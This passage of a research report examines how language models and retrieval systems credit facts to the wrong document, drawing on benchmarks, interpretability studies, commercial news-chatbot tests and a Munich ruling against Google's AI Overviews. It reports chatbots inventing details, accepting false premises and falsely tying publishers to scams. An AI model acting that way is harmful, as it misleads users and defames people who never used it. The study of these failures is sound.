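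Yes-or-no questions make errors even harder to trace. Feng asked the same seven models whether a state's limit was above a given threshold, and each of their 910 repeated wrong answers matched several sources, about 50 on average. An evaluator who wants to trace errors should therefore ask for specific figures, preferably ones that occur in only one document.

### French tax law, from memory and with retrieval

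The Medicaid models had no documents to confuse, except in the test with planted values. FiscalQA Pro, a benchmark that Cymbler, Guez and Fabre released in 2026, is closer to a retrieval system. Its questions cover amounts in the French tax code on stated dates, and the correct amount depends on which version of an article applied then. Feng re-scored 11 models' published answers to 209 questions.

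In one condition the models answered from memory. In another, they had passages retrieved from a collection that contained only current versions of the law. The models gave 1,952 wrong answers from memory and 2,027 with the retrieved passages, so this retrieval made them slightly less accurate overall.

Feng counted how many wrong answers matched only amounts from another version of the law, using three successively longer lists of records.

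| Records on the list | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts for the benchmark's other dates | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Also every amount in all other versions of the article | 32.6% | 79.5% |
| Also the other amounts in the version that applied | 21.4% | 65.6% |

With retrieval, an evaluator could report from the same answers that confusion between versions explains 1% of the errors or nearly 80%, depending on the list used. The shortest list covers only the dates in the benchmark and misses most of the amounts a model could have copied. The longest list makes some errors ambiguous, because a single article can contain several amounts. Of the answers that had matched only another version, 283 also matched a different amount in the applicable version, so the model may have used either the wrong version or the wrong line of the right one.

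When a model answers from memory, an evaluator has little besides the list to work with. The model may have been trained on many versions of an article, and on textbooks and websites that quote them, and there is no prompt to inspect. A match with an old version shows at most that the answer resembles it.

A retrieval system leaves better evidence, because its operator can look up which passages the model received. Feng found that 72.8% of the wrong answers in the retrieval condition were amounts that appeared in a version the search had returned. 59.9% matched an amount in today's law that did not appear in the version that applied, which rules out the wrong-line explanation for those answers. Copying from the retrieved text is the most likely cause of most of them. The remaining errors had a FENG value of 0.24, close to the 0.27 for answers from memory, so the models also seem to have confused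 versions independently of the search.

Most of these errors probably come from the collection or the search rather than the reader model. The tax code collection held only current law, so the search could not return an older version however well it ranked passages. In the Treasury system, the correct statement was in the collection, but the search often ranked another one above it. A date filter could help with the Treasury statements, but it can't retrieve a version of the tax code that isn't in the collection.

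### What Seekr could learn from more than the answer

Feng's proof covers procedures that use only the question, the answer and the reference records. Seekr had more information because it compared the same questions with and without neighbouring statements, which can show that the neighbours caused errors even if no single error can be traced to its source. According to Sugue, the company also used "attribution" to track which source shaped each answer.

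Sugue doesn't explain the procedure, but it was probably the one Seekr sells, which removes a source from the prompt, has the model answer again and measures how much the answer changes. Seekr's developer guide, *Get context attribution*, identifies the algorithm as ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues at MIT designed to find the parts of a prompt that led a model to make a given statement.

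Feng's proof does not rule out this method, because the method reruns the model. If the 2020 figure disappears from an answer when the 2020 statement is removed, and stays when the other statements are removed, that is much stronger evidence that the model used the 2020 statement than a matching number would be. But if the model can also find that figure in the comparison column of the 2021 statement, removing the 2020 statement may change nothing, even if the model originally used it. *Context attribution*, another page of Seekr's documentation, warns that the scores don't guarantee a causal relationship in all cases.

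Sugue doesn't report how many wrong answers Seekr traced to a neighbouring statement, so it is unclear how much of the drop this method explains. The eight and four lost answers can't replace that count, because some of them may be misreadings of the correct statement in a longer prompt. Accuracy can also miss wrong-document use, because a model that takes a figure from the wrong year's statement still answers correctly if the figure is the same in both.

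## Why models mix up documents in the same prompt

When Seekr put similar Treasury statements beside the right one, the prompt became longer, held more documents, and included some that closely resembled the right one. Any of these changes could explain the drop in correct answers. Other researchers have varied them separately, mostly with small open models, and their results suggest that similarity between documents causes most of the errors.

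### A longer prompt

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested how prompt length affects accuracy on a simple lookup task, using five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text, and ended by asking for the river's code. When the surrounding text was neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, four of the five models gave the right code at least 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so even with 32,768 tokens in the prompt. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

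This contradicts an earlier experiment by Du and colleagues, who hid the filler from the model's attention but left every other token at its original position. Accuracy still fell, which seemed to show that length alone reduces accuracy. Liu repeated this on the lookup task and found that hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at the longest setting, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. This is probably because hidden filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. Du's method therefore probably overstates the effect of length, at least for lookup. Length may matter more for other tasks. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of visible blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%.

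In Liu's filler test, the model looks up a code, which takes very little reading. The test can rule out length as the main cause of failure on a task this easy, but it can't produce a misattribution, because the neutral filler contains no second document to take a wrong answer from.

### More documents

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents in a prompt without changing its total length. They used MuSiQue, a set of 2,417 questions that each come with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of the paragraphs contain the facts needed for the answer, and the others are distractors on related subjects. They removed the distractors in steps until only the necessary paragraphs remained. At each step, they added text from the same Wikipedia pages to the remaining paragraphs to keep the length constant and the necessary facts in roughly the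 same places.

Most of the six models, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families, scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, but Qwen2 scored similarly regardless of the number of documents. In a revised version of the paper, extra documents lowered scores by up to 20%, while Qwen2.5's scores held steady.

A follow-up experiment by Levy and colleagues makes it doubtful that the number of documents is itself a problem. When they replaced the related distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. In their main experiment, removing a document also removed a passage that a search had picked for its similarity to the question, and the text that replaced it came from a page already in the prompt. The number of documents and the amount of competing text therefore fell together.

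Every question in this set required the model to connect two facts. The score was the overlap between the model's words and the expected answer, so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a distractor, a misreading of the right paragraph or a failure to connect the facts.

### Documents that resemble the right one

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the effect of resemblance directly in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models a question and 20 snippets of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the passages that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the easier condition, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with passages from far down the ranking. Both conditions had the same number of snippets and almost the same length. The researchers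 excluded any other passage that contained the answer.

| Model | Answer snippet alone | With 19 strong distractors | With 4 strong and 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The table shows how often each model's answer exactly matched the expected one. With weaker distractors, Phi-2 regained 6.0 points and Qwen 4.5. Qwen's gain could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 9.5. On a more lenient measure, the share of outputs that contain the expected answer anywhere, Phi-2 rose by 7 points and Qwen by 9, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

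Resemblance therefore had an effect when length and number were fixed, but swapping the distractors recovered only 15% to 21% of the exact-match loss. The rest could come from length, the number of snippets, or the four strong distractors that remained. With 80-word snippets, Qwen's exact-match gain disappeared, but the strong distractors had lowered its score by only 1.5 points in that setting, so there was little to regain.

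As a test of misattribution, the experiment has the same limitation as Levy's. Repantis and colleagues marked answers right or wrong but didn't record which snippet a wrong answer came from. They also didn't ask what any particular document said.

Liu's lookup task shows a much larger effect, because its filler can compete more directly with the target sentence, which gave a code for the river. In some prompts, the filler sentences had the same form as the target, but the object in each was chosen at random from 51 nouns, so some gave a second code for the river. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models' accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other sentence mentioned the river, and 25% to 52% when at least one did.

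That drop is less alarming than it looks, because when two sentences give different codes for the river, nothing in the prompt marks one as correct, and even a perfect reader could only guess. The tavoridine results present the same problem when their chunks lose their titles, because 4 and 11 mmHg are then two values for one key. The near-perfect score for sentences about other objects is more encouraging. It suggests that even very small models can keep similar facts apart when each has a distinct name right beside it.

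Liu also measured how much attention the target sentence received. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel using different learned parameters. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so the target's share, a*, depends on how everything else in the prompt scores. If the target scores 8 and a thousand neutral tokens score 0 each, the target gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1,000), or 75%. Adding another thousand neutral tokens would reduce this to 60%. Adding a single token that also scores 8 instead would reduce it to 43%.

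The measurements fit this picture. In the heads that attended most to the target, the target's share of attention fell from 51–77% in a short prompt to 17–31% among competing sentences. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely fell until the share dropped to about 35%, then fell steeply. But when no sentence gave the river a second code, attention explained only 2–10% of the losses, which were small. Liu also only observed attention and did not raise or lower it to see whether the answer changed.

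### Large collections of similar documents

All these tests used old or very small models. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models with up to 480 billion parameters, including several from 2025, and processed 172 billion tokens. Roig's software filled a database with invented facts and then generated documents from it using templates, so the correct answers were known in advance and the models couldn't have memorised them.

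Three of the study's scores are relevant here. *Grounding* is accuracy on questions that one document answers. *Aggregation* is accuracy on questions that need several documents, such as a count or a comparison. *Fabrication* is how often a model gives a specific answer to a question that has none. The results below are for four of the models, with 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt.

| Model | Grounding | Aggregation | Fabrication (lower is better) |
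|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96% | 95% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 73% | 53% |

A model can evidently be good at finding facts but bad at reporting that a fact is missing. The weaker models were much worse at combining documents than at reading one, while the best models were almost as good at both. The gap widened with larger collections. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, the grounding score of Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 82% and its aggregation score from 93% to 61%. Fabrication usually rose as well. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take such a long prompt fabricated answers more than 10% of the time, even at their best settings.

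These results don't separate the three candidate causes. Longer prompts in this study also contain more documents, and documents from shared templates closely resemble one another, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

Roig's introduction mentions facts misattributed across documents as one of the dangers, but no score counts them separately. The closest measure is the fabrication questions about a field missing from a particular document. If a contract has no end date, a model might invent one or copy the date from the contract next to it, and both count as fabrication. Wrong answers to the grounding questions could also be values from a neighbouring document. Aggregation errors could have many causes, including bad arithmetic. Since every fact came from a database and Roig published the models' raw outputs, someone could count how many wrong answers match a value from another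 document. That would give an estimate for dozens of models with little work, though the source of an answer would be ambiguous when two records share a value, as Feng describes.

*CiteVQA* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions from screenshots of pages and point to the evidence for each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more recent commercial model, found 68.9% of the evidence when it had one document, but 55.3% when the evidence lay in several. Answer accuracy stayed fairly stable, so it didn't reflect this drop in attribution. Most of the failures were citations of the wrong page or the wrong item on a page, but the results don't show how often the wrong page belonged to the wrong document.

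### Linking a result to its paper

To answer the doctor correctly, a model needs some internal link between "paper A" and "4 mmHg". Researchers call forming such links "binding" and have studied it mostly with short invented texts, such as a list of people and the foods they love.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. In "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", the vectors for "Ann" and "ale" would carry one tag and the vectors for "Joe" and "jam" another. When asked what Ann loves, the model would look for the attribute with her tag. To test this, they swapped the positions of the two attributes' internal vectors. The model still paired each attribute with its original owner, so it must have used something inside the vectors rather than their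 positions in the text.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) then identified a part of the vectors that encodes the order in which the pairs appear, and showed that changing it alters the binding. The tag therefore seems to work partly by numbering the pairs in order.

Serial numbers become unreliable in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three signals at work together:

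- a *positional* signal, which points to the pair's place in the list;
- a *lexical* signal, which points to whatever shares a pair with the name in the question;
- a *reflexive* signal, which points directly to the answer word itself.

Researchers separated the signals by transferring a model's internal state from one text to another. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the model's state at the end of the second text and inserted it into the run on the first, just before the model looked up its answer. If the state encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the answer should be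 "pie". The model gave all three answers, in proportions that depended on where the pairs were.

With 20 groups in the text, the positional signal controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and spread over neighbouring groups instead of picking out one. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed precise there and had most of the influence on the answer. When the team put 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened, leaving the model more dependent on the imprecise positional one.

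If the same mechanism links facts to documents, wrong figures should come more often from the documents next to the right one, especially in the middle of a long prompt and when the paper's name is far from its result. That would be easy to check, but there seems to be no published test of binding between a fact and the document that contains it. Documents also differ from people in a list, because a document's name may appear only once, hundreds of words before the figure, and everything in between belongs to it too.

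The closest work, *PAIR* (2026), describes a training set of 4,312 artificial examples, each a stream of records with the same fields, such as dates, people and versions. The question asks for one field of one event without giving the record's identifier, so the model must first work out which record is meant. Its designers made the set partly because, during development, they had seen a model find the relevant part of a long text but fail to connect a reference to the right event. This observation is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but they used the examples to train a model, not to find out how this binding fails.

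### When the model has the right link and doesn't use it

A model can answer wrongly even when its internal state retains the correct binding. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the right action word from the model's internal state. Two models made too few mistakes to analyse. When the other 14 answered wrongly, the probe still found the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a guess among the eight.

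A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the team intervened on the model's internal state, pushing it towards the probe's answer whenever the model's answer differed. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected fewer mistakes. The method also made some correct answers wrong, because the probe is sometimes wrong.

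This affects which remedy will work. Suppose a model reads both tavoridine abstracts correctly and binds 11 mmHg to paper B, but still answers "11" when asked about paper A. Separating the abstracts during encoding would not help, because the model had already encoded them correctly. How often this happens with documents is unknown. In the word-pair task it was fairly rare in the better models because they made few mistakes; Qwen2.5-14B, for example, got 98% right.

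### Deciding to cite, and choosing what to cite

Van Dort and Heuss found that a matching name helps to trigger a citation, and they traced how the decision to cite develops inside Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts contained a sentence such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. They measured whether the model was more likely to follow the answer with an opening bracket, which begins a citation, or with a full stop.

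The model's first layer adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and attention then carries it to the same word in the question. Van Dort and Heuss swapped the internal vector at that second "Uganda" between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document. This was enough to switch citing on or off, even though the text of the question was identical. The vector apparently encodes roughly "this name also appears in the document". Layers 10 to 20 process this information further, using many heads. Disrupting a single head could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring one typically brought back only 10% to 30%, so the model seems to need several conditions at once. Late layers then raise the score of the bracket above that of the full stop.

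The researchers could also correct citation errors by adjusting the parts they had identified. Strengthening those parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations. Weakening a stricter selection of parts by 40% removed nine of 13 citations that the model should not have made.

These results concern whether the model cites, not which document it names. On 6,808 questions with several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right set from 0.1% to 2.4%. Despite this large relative gain, almost every answer still had missing, extra or badly formatted citations. Making the model more likely to cite evidently does not enable it to choose the right document.

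Once the model has opened a bracket, the label is a matter of next-token prediction like any other word. *Citation Failure* (2025) turns this into a score for each document: the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its label,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the opening bracket, the digit 4 and the closing bracket have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, document 4 scores 0.70. If the digit 5 has a probability of 0.35, document 5 scores 0.67. These scores can show a near tie that isn't visible in the finished answer, but they can't show why document 4 scored higher.

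The words around a document are one influence on that choice. In a Leiden doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested the effect of labelling each document as written by a human or by a language model. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 each had to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. Only one passage per question contained the expected answer.

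Labelling documents as written by a human or a model changed the quality of the citations by 3% to 18%. All three models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human, whether or not the label was true. In one test, humans had written the relevant passages and a model had rewritten the others. Without labels, 53.5% of Llama 3's citations pointed to the right passage. True labels raised this to 59.9%, and swapped labels lowered it to 44.8%. The share of correct answers stayed between 76% and 79%. So a label unrelated to a document's content can change which documents a model cites while leaving its answers almost unchanged, as one would expect if citations and answers come from partly separate processes.

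In the baseline test without labels, on questions people had typed into Google, about 64% of GPT-4's citations and about half of Mistral's pointed to the passage with the expected answer. The rest look like wrong-source citations, though some may be defensible, since a passage without the exact expected answer can still support part of a sentence. Both models are very old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

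Abolghasemi tested authorship labels, not titles, so the thesis doesn't show whether adding a paper's title to each chunk reduces mix-ups. It does show that developers can't assume such metadata is neutral, since anything they attach to a document may affect how often the model cites it.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, trace an answer much as ContextCite does, by removing parts of the prompt, in this case one sentence at a time. For each removal, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words with and without the sentence, at every token r of the answer, and add up the differences:

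JSD(cᵢ) = Σⱼ JSD( P(rⱼ | C, Q) ‖ P(rⱼ | C without cᵢ, Q) )

C is the context, Q the question and cᵢ the removed sentence. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. If removing paper B's result takes the probability of "11" from 90% to 10%, with "4" as the only alternative, that token contributes about 0.53 bits.

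The method takes the sentence with the highest total as the source. On average, it picked the sentence that human annotators had marked about 11% more often than earlier methods did, including ContextCite. But the benchmark scores methods on finding the correct source, so the study doesn't show how well this one works when the model has used a wrong source.

Li and colleagues also ranked attention heads by how much their output changed when the key sentence was removed. A head whose output changes doesn't necessarily determine the answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason for caution here, although it studies a different choice, between a retrieved passage and the model's memory. For example, a model that remembers Paris as an answer might receive a passage that says Rome. On 112 such conflicts, Yu, Xing and colleagues measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's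 internal state moved when the conflicting passage replaced an agreeing one. That distance ranked the two kinds of choice correctly 96% of the time, compared with 59% for the state's position along one particular direction.

The ranking of the two methods reversed when the team tried to change the model's choice. Pushing the state along that direction worked better than distance-based pushes of the same size, and it disturbed other answers less. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, pushing along the direction flipped 215 of 500 answers that had originally come from memory. The best predictor of which source a model will follow is not necessarily the best thing to adjust to change its choice. The same could be true of Liu's attention measurements.

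One control condition comes closer to a conflict between documents because the prompt contained evidence for both answers. Llama gave the answer from its memory in 65% of 113 cases, the new answer in 7%, and neither in 28%. Memory may therefore affect which of two conflicting documents a model follows. Since one document always agreed with the model's memory, this result can't show what the model would do with two unfamiliar papers, such as the tavoridine abstracts.

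### Which causes have been tested

Some of the causal claims are fairly secure because changing the prompt is an intervention. Strong distractors lower accuracy compared with weak ones, at least in small models, and a false authorship label shifts citations. Interventions inside models support three more claims: positional, lexical and reflexive signals control which item a model retrieves from a list, steering a model towards a link it already has can correct some wrong answers, and a matching name helps to trigger a citation.

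These results are linked mostly by correlation or guesswork. Similar text draws attention away from the right passage, and accuracy falls at the same time, but nobody has shown that restoring that attention corrects the answer, or that a blurred binding signal causes a model to report paper B's result as paper A's. A convincing test would be to give a model two invented abstracts, change only the internal signal that links a result to its paper, and check whether the model then credits the result to the other paper.

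## Commercial chatbots that answer from a neighbouring source

In the experiments on similar documents, researchers controlled everything in the prompt but mostly used small models. Commercial chatbots use much stronger models and search the open web. Outsiders can't control what the search returns and usually see only the answer and its links. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of these chatbots on the day's news and sorted the wrong answers by cause. By their count, the chatbots answered from a different article on the same topic ten times as often as they misread the right one.

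### Questions from the same day's news

For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of an English original. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The researchers put all 2,100 questions to every chatbot, with its provider's web search turned on.

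Each question had five options. The wrong ones included misattributions and values close to the correct one, so a chatbot that found a different article on the same topic would often find support for a wrong option. Software marked the letter the chatbot chose, and the right option got credit whether or not the chatbot had used the BBC's article.

Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These versions all date from 2025, and newer ones have since come out. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services.

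Ordinary users would probably see more errors than this. When the team asked questions both ways on one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. BBC stories, or at least other outlets' versions of them, also tend to be easy to find on the web.

### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. Three language models then assigned each one to a category.

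| Error | Answers | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The chatbot found a relevant source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The chatbot found the right information but gave a malformed response |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The chatbot preferred its own reasoning or beliefs to the sources |
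| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The chatbot credited a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | The chatbot found the right source and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | The chatbot dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" |

*Source divergence* affected about one answer in 26, while the chatbots misread the right source in about one in 257. Source divergence and retrieval failure together account for 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck, as it seemed to be in the Treasury test.

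The categories are approximate. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and two agreed on another 36.1%. A fixed order of priority settled the rest. No human has checked a sample. Still, source divergence is probably more common than misreading, because the two would be equally common only if the judges had mislabelled about 220 misreadings as source divergence.

### Three kinds of source divergence

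Suzgun and colleagues describe three ways in which a chatbot ends up with a neighbouring source's answer.

*Cross-lingual source substitution* is common in Hindi. When asked what percentage of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%. The figure was 7% in the BBC Hindi article, but 10% to 12% in English-language maritime reports. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely than for a user in India.

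A *scope mismatch* can happen within one language. The source covers the right topic but for a different period, group or level of detail. In the study's examples, a chatbot gave a figure for crude oil imports when asked about all imports, and a count of men who play cricket when asked about men and women together. A system would make the same mistake if it answered a question about everyone in a tavoridine trial with the result for patients over 65.

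*Quote-attribution displacement* occurs when the chatbot hasn't found the article that quotes a speaker and answers from general knowledge of the subject instead. The paper's only labelled example comes from a separate set of trick questions, each with one false detail. A BBC article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a plan for the US government. The question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had given. The correct response was that there wasn't enough information, but a chatbot that matched the number but not its source would choose 53%.

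That would closely resemble the tavoridine error, with a real figure credited to the wrong organisation, although here the question introduces the mistake. The four chatbots given the trick questions often failed to correct such mistakes. They scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same days, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the trick questions. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

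### Wrong evidence or invention?

Suzgun and colleagues call source divergence a failure of "evidence binding", meaning that the system doesn't tie its answer to the particular statement and source that the question requires. On this view, the chatbot takes its answer from the wrong source rather than inventing it. The term covers the whole system, including the search, whereas Feng and Steinhardt studied binding inside a model.

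Telling GPT-5 to stick to its sources would not have helped with the merchant mariners, because it apparently did stick to one. A source-blind check would pass the answer for the same reason. Better indexing of Hindi pages, or ranking them higher in search, might have prevented the error.

As further evidence, Suzgun and colleagues point out that chatbots from all four companies tended to give the same wrong answers in Hindi. Chatbots that made up their answers independently would be less likely to agree. But each question had only four wrong options, so two chatbots guessing at random would agree on a quarter of the questions they both got wrong. Suzgun and colleagues do not report the actual rate of agreement for comparison.

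In one of the paper's sample responses, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to give the budget per episode of *Heated Rivalry*, a Canadian television series. The correct option was C$5 million, and Claude's response listed two sources that put the budget at less than $5 million. It then chose C$3.6 million, because a third source gave "about $3.6 million". According to the BBC article, that is the same budget in US dollars. This is wrong-document use, because the search had found the right figure and the model took another one from a neighbouring source.

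Grok 4 made a similar mistake about the size of a land grant in Florida that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a formerly enslaved woman, administered from 1813. The correct answer was 2.02 hectares, or five acres. Grok's response mentioned a five-acre grant but chose the option that matched a later grant of 350 acres. When Gemini 3 Pro wrongly gave US tariff revenue as $320 billion, its response also mentioned a source that gave the correct figure, $240 billion, as an annual rate.

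The paper prints 11 examples of retrieval and grounding failures, and in these three the response contains the figure that supports the correct option. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so the examples can't be used to estimate a rate, and the paper doesn't state how the judges categorised each one. But they suggest that some errors blamed on the search happened after it had succeeded. Suzgun and colleagues concede that their categories don't cleanly separate the search from the model, since the model writes the queries and selects among the results.

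Another of the 11 looks more like invention. After a school shooting in British Columbia, a town councillor waited until after 17:00 to learn that his wife was safe. Gemini 3 Pro said he found out at 15:30, a time it had worked out from the start of the attack and the reported length of the lockdown. None of the sources it described gave that time for the councillor. The quote-attribution displacement category also includes invention, because it covers chatbots that fill a gap from general knowledge instead of reporting a source faithfully. The evidence-binding account fits the merchant mariners example well, but it probably doesn't fit all 490 errors.

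### When a different source becomes a misattribution

The question about merchant mariners didn't mention the BBC. Someone who asked it would want the true percentage, and a maritime publication may be as good a source for that as a news article. GPT-5's answer was wrong by the study's answer key, but it named the site it had used and didn't misattribute the figure. If the question had been what percentage BBC Hindi reported, "10%" would have been a false statement about BBC Hindi, even if the figure was accurate.

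One of the printed questions does name its source. It asked which military specialisations appeared in an Azerbaijani recruit's contract "according to the BBC article" on Azerbaijanis fighting for Russia. The article listed tank division, infantry and grenadier. GPT-5 chose the option with "driver" in place of "grenadier", and explained that this came from another outlet, Kavkaz.Realii. The chosen option therefore misattributes "driver" to the BBC, and a reader would learn its real source only from the explanation.

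Other questions are ambiguous. One asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show "according to the report", without specifying which report. The BBC's figure was 125 million, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 135 million from other outlets. Gemini's response also cited audience measurements of 124.9 million for the game and 128.2 million for the show, so the BBC may have printed the figure for the game. In that case neither answer was quite right for the show, although 125 million was still what the BBC reported. Unless the user names the source, a chatbot can't reliably tell whether the question is about the show's actual audience or the figure in a particular report.

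Suzgun and colleagues don't count how many questions named an article, so the 490 errors don't give a rate of misattribution. Some of the 67 cases of entity misbinding may also belong in that rate. The team has released its questions and the chatbots' responses, so someone could select the questions that name an article and check which source each wrong answer came from. They would also need to check the correct answers, because the scoring counted the right option as a success even when the chatbot cited the wrong source for it.

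Some chatbots may not have access to the named article. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and AI companies seem to differ in how far they comply. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. A chatbot that can't open the BBC's article has the same problem as the French tax system whose collection held only current law. It can decline to answer or look for another outlet that quotes the article.

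### A publisher described as a scam

One trick question confused the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had died at 84, with his living son, Jesse Jackson Jr. The question named the son as the man who had died and asked for his birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name, using pages about the son, and didn't correct the false claim of his death.

In real use, a mix-up like this can harm someone who never used the chatbot. In Germany, two publishing companies took Google to court over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. For some searches, the summaries linked the publishers to scams and dubious subscription schemes (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). One summary described a publisher as "known" for shady practices and added advice for users. The publishers gave sworn statements that they had no connection to such businesses.

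The court found that Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that the search results did not contain the system's claims about the publishers. If that is right, the model attached the accusations to the publishers when it wrote the summary, though the search may have contributed by returning pages about the other companies. Because So's article doesn't name those companies, it isn't clear whether similar names caused the confusion. Researchers can trace this kind of error more exactly in experiments with documents about people who share a name, because they know what each document contains.

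Google argued that users know AI answers can be unreliable and can check them against the links. The court replied that the possibility of checking didn't excuse Google, since the summaries made complete statements of their own. The experiments on trust in citations support the court on the practical point, because few participants checked the links. The court also thought Google could have compared its summaries with the underlying websites, though only a source-aware check would catch this error.

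On 28 May 2026, the Munich court held Google directly liable, reasoning that AI Overviews are the company's own content and not mere search results (LG München I, 2026). It issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims and ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google replied that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, so a higher court may still overturn the ruling.

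## Choosing the document before the passage in company filings

In both the Treasury and news tests, searching seemed to cause more errors than reading. A news chatbot has to search the whole web, but an organisation with its own collection can make its software choose a document first, then search only that document for passages. Researchers have tested this mostly on reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, especially the 10-K, an annual report of 100 to 300 pages.

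### How a passage loses its company and year

Suppose a collection holds the 2024 annual reports of two invented companies, Harwick Foods and Delmere Foods. Harwick's report contains the sentence "Net sales increased 6% compared with the prior year, primarily due to higher selling prices." Delmere's has the same sentence with 3% instead of 6%. Each company's name is on the cover, but the text inside uses "we" or "the Company", and the year appears only at the top of the section, a page before this sentence.

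An analyst asks how much Harwick's net sales grew in 2024. After the software splits the reports, neither chunk contains "Harwick" or "2024", so the search has as little information to tell them apart as it did with the tavoridine abstracts. If Delmere's chunk ranks first, the reader model may well report that Harwick's sales grew by 3%. Harwick's report for 2023 could cause a similar error, since it also compares sales with "the prior year".

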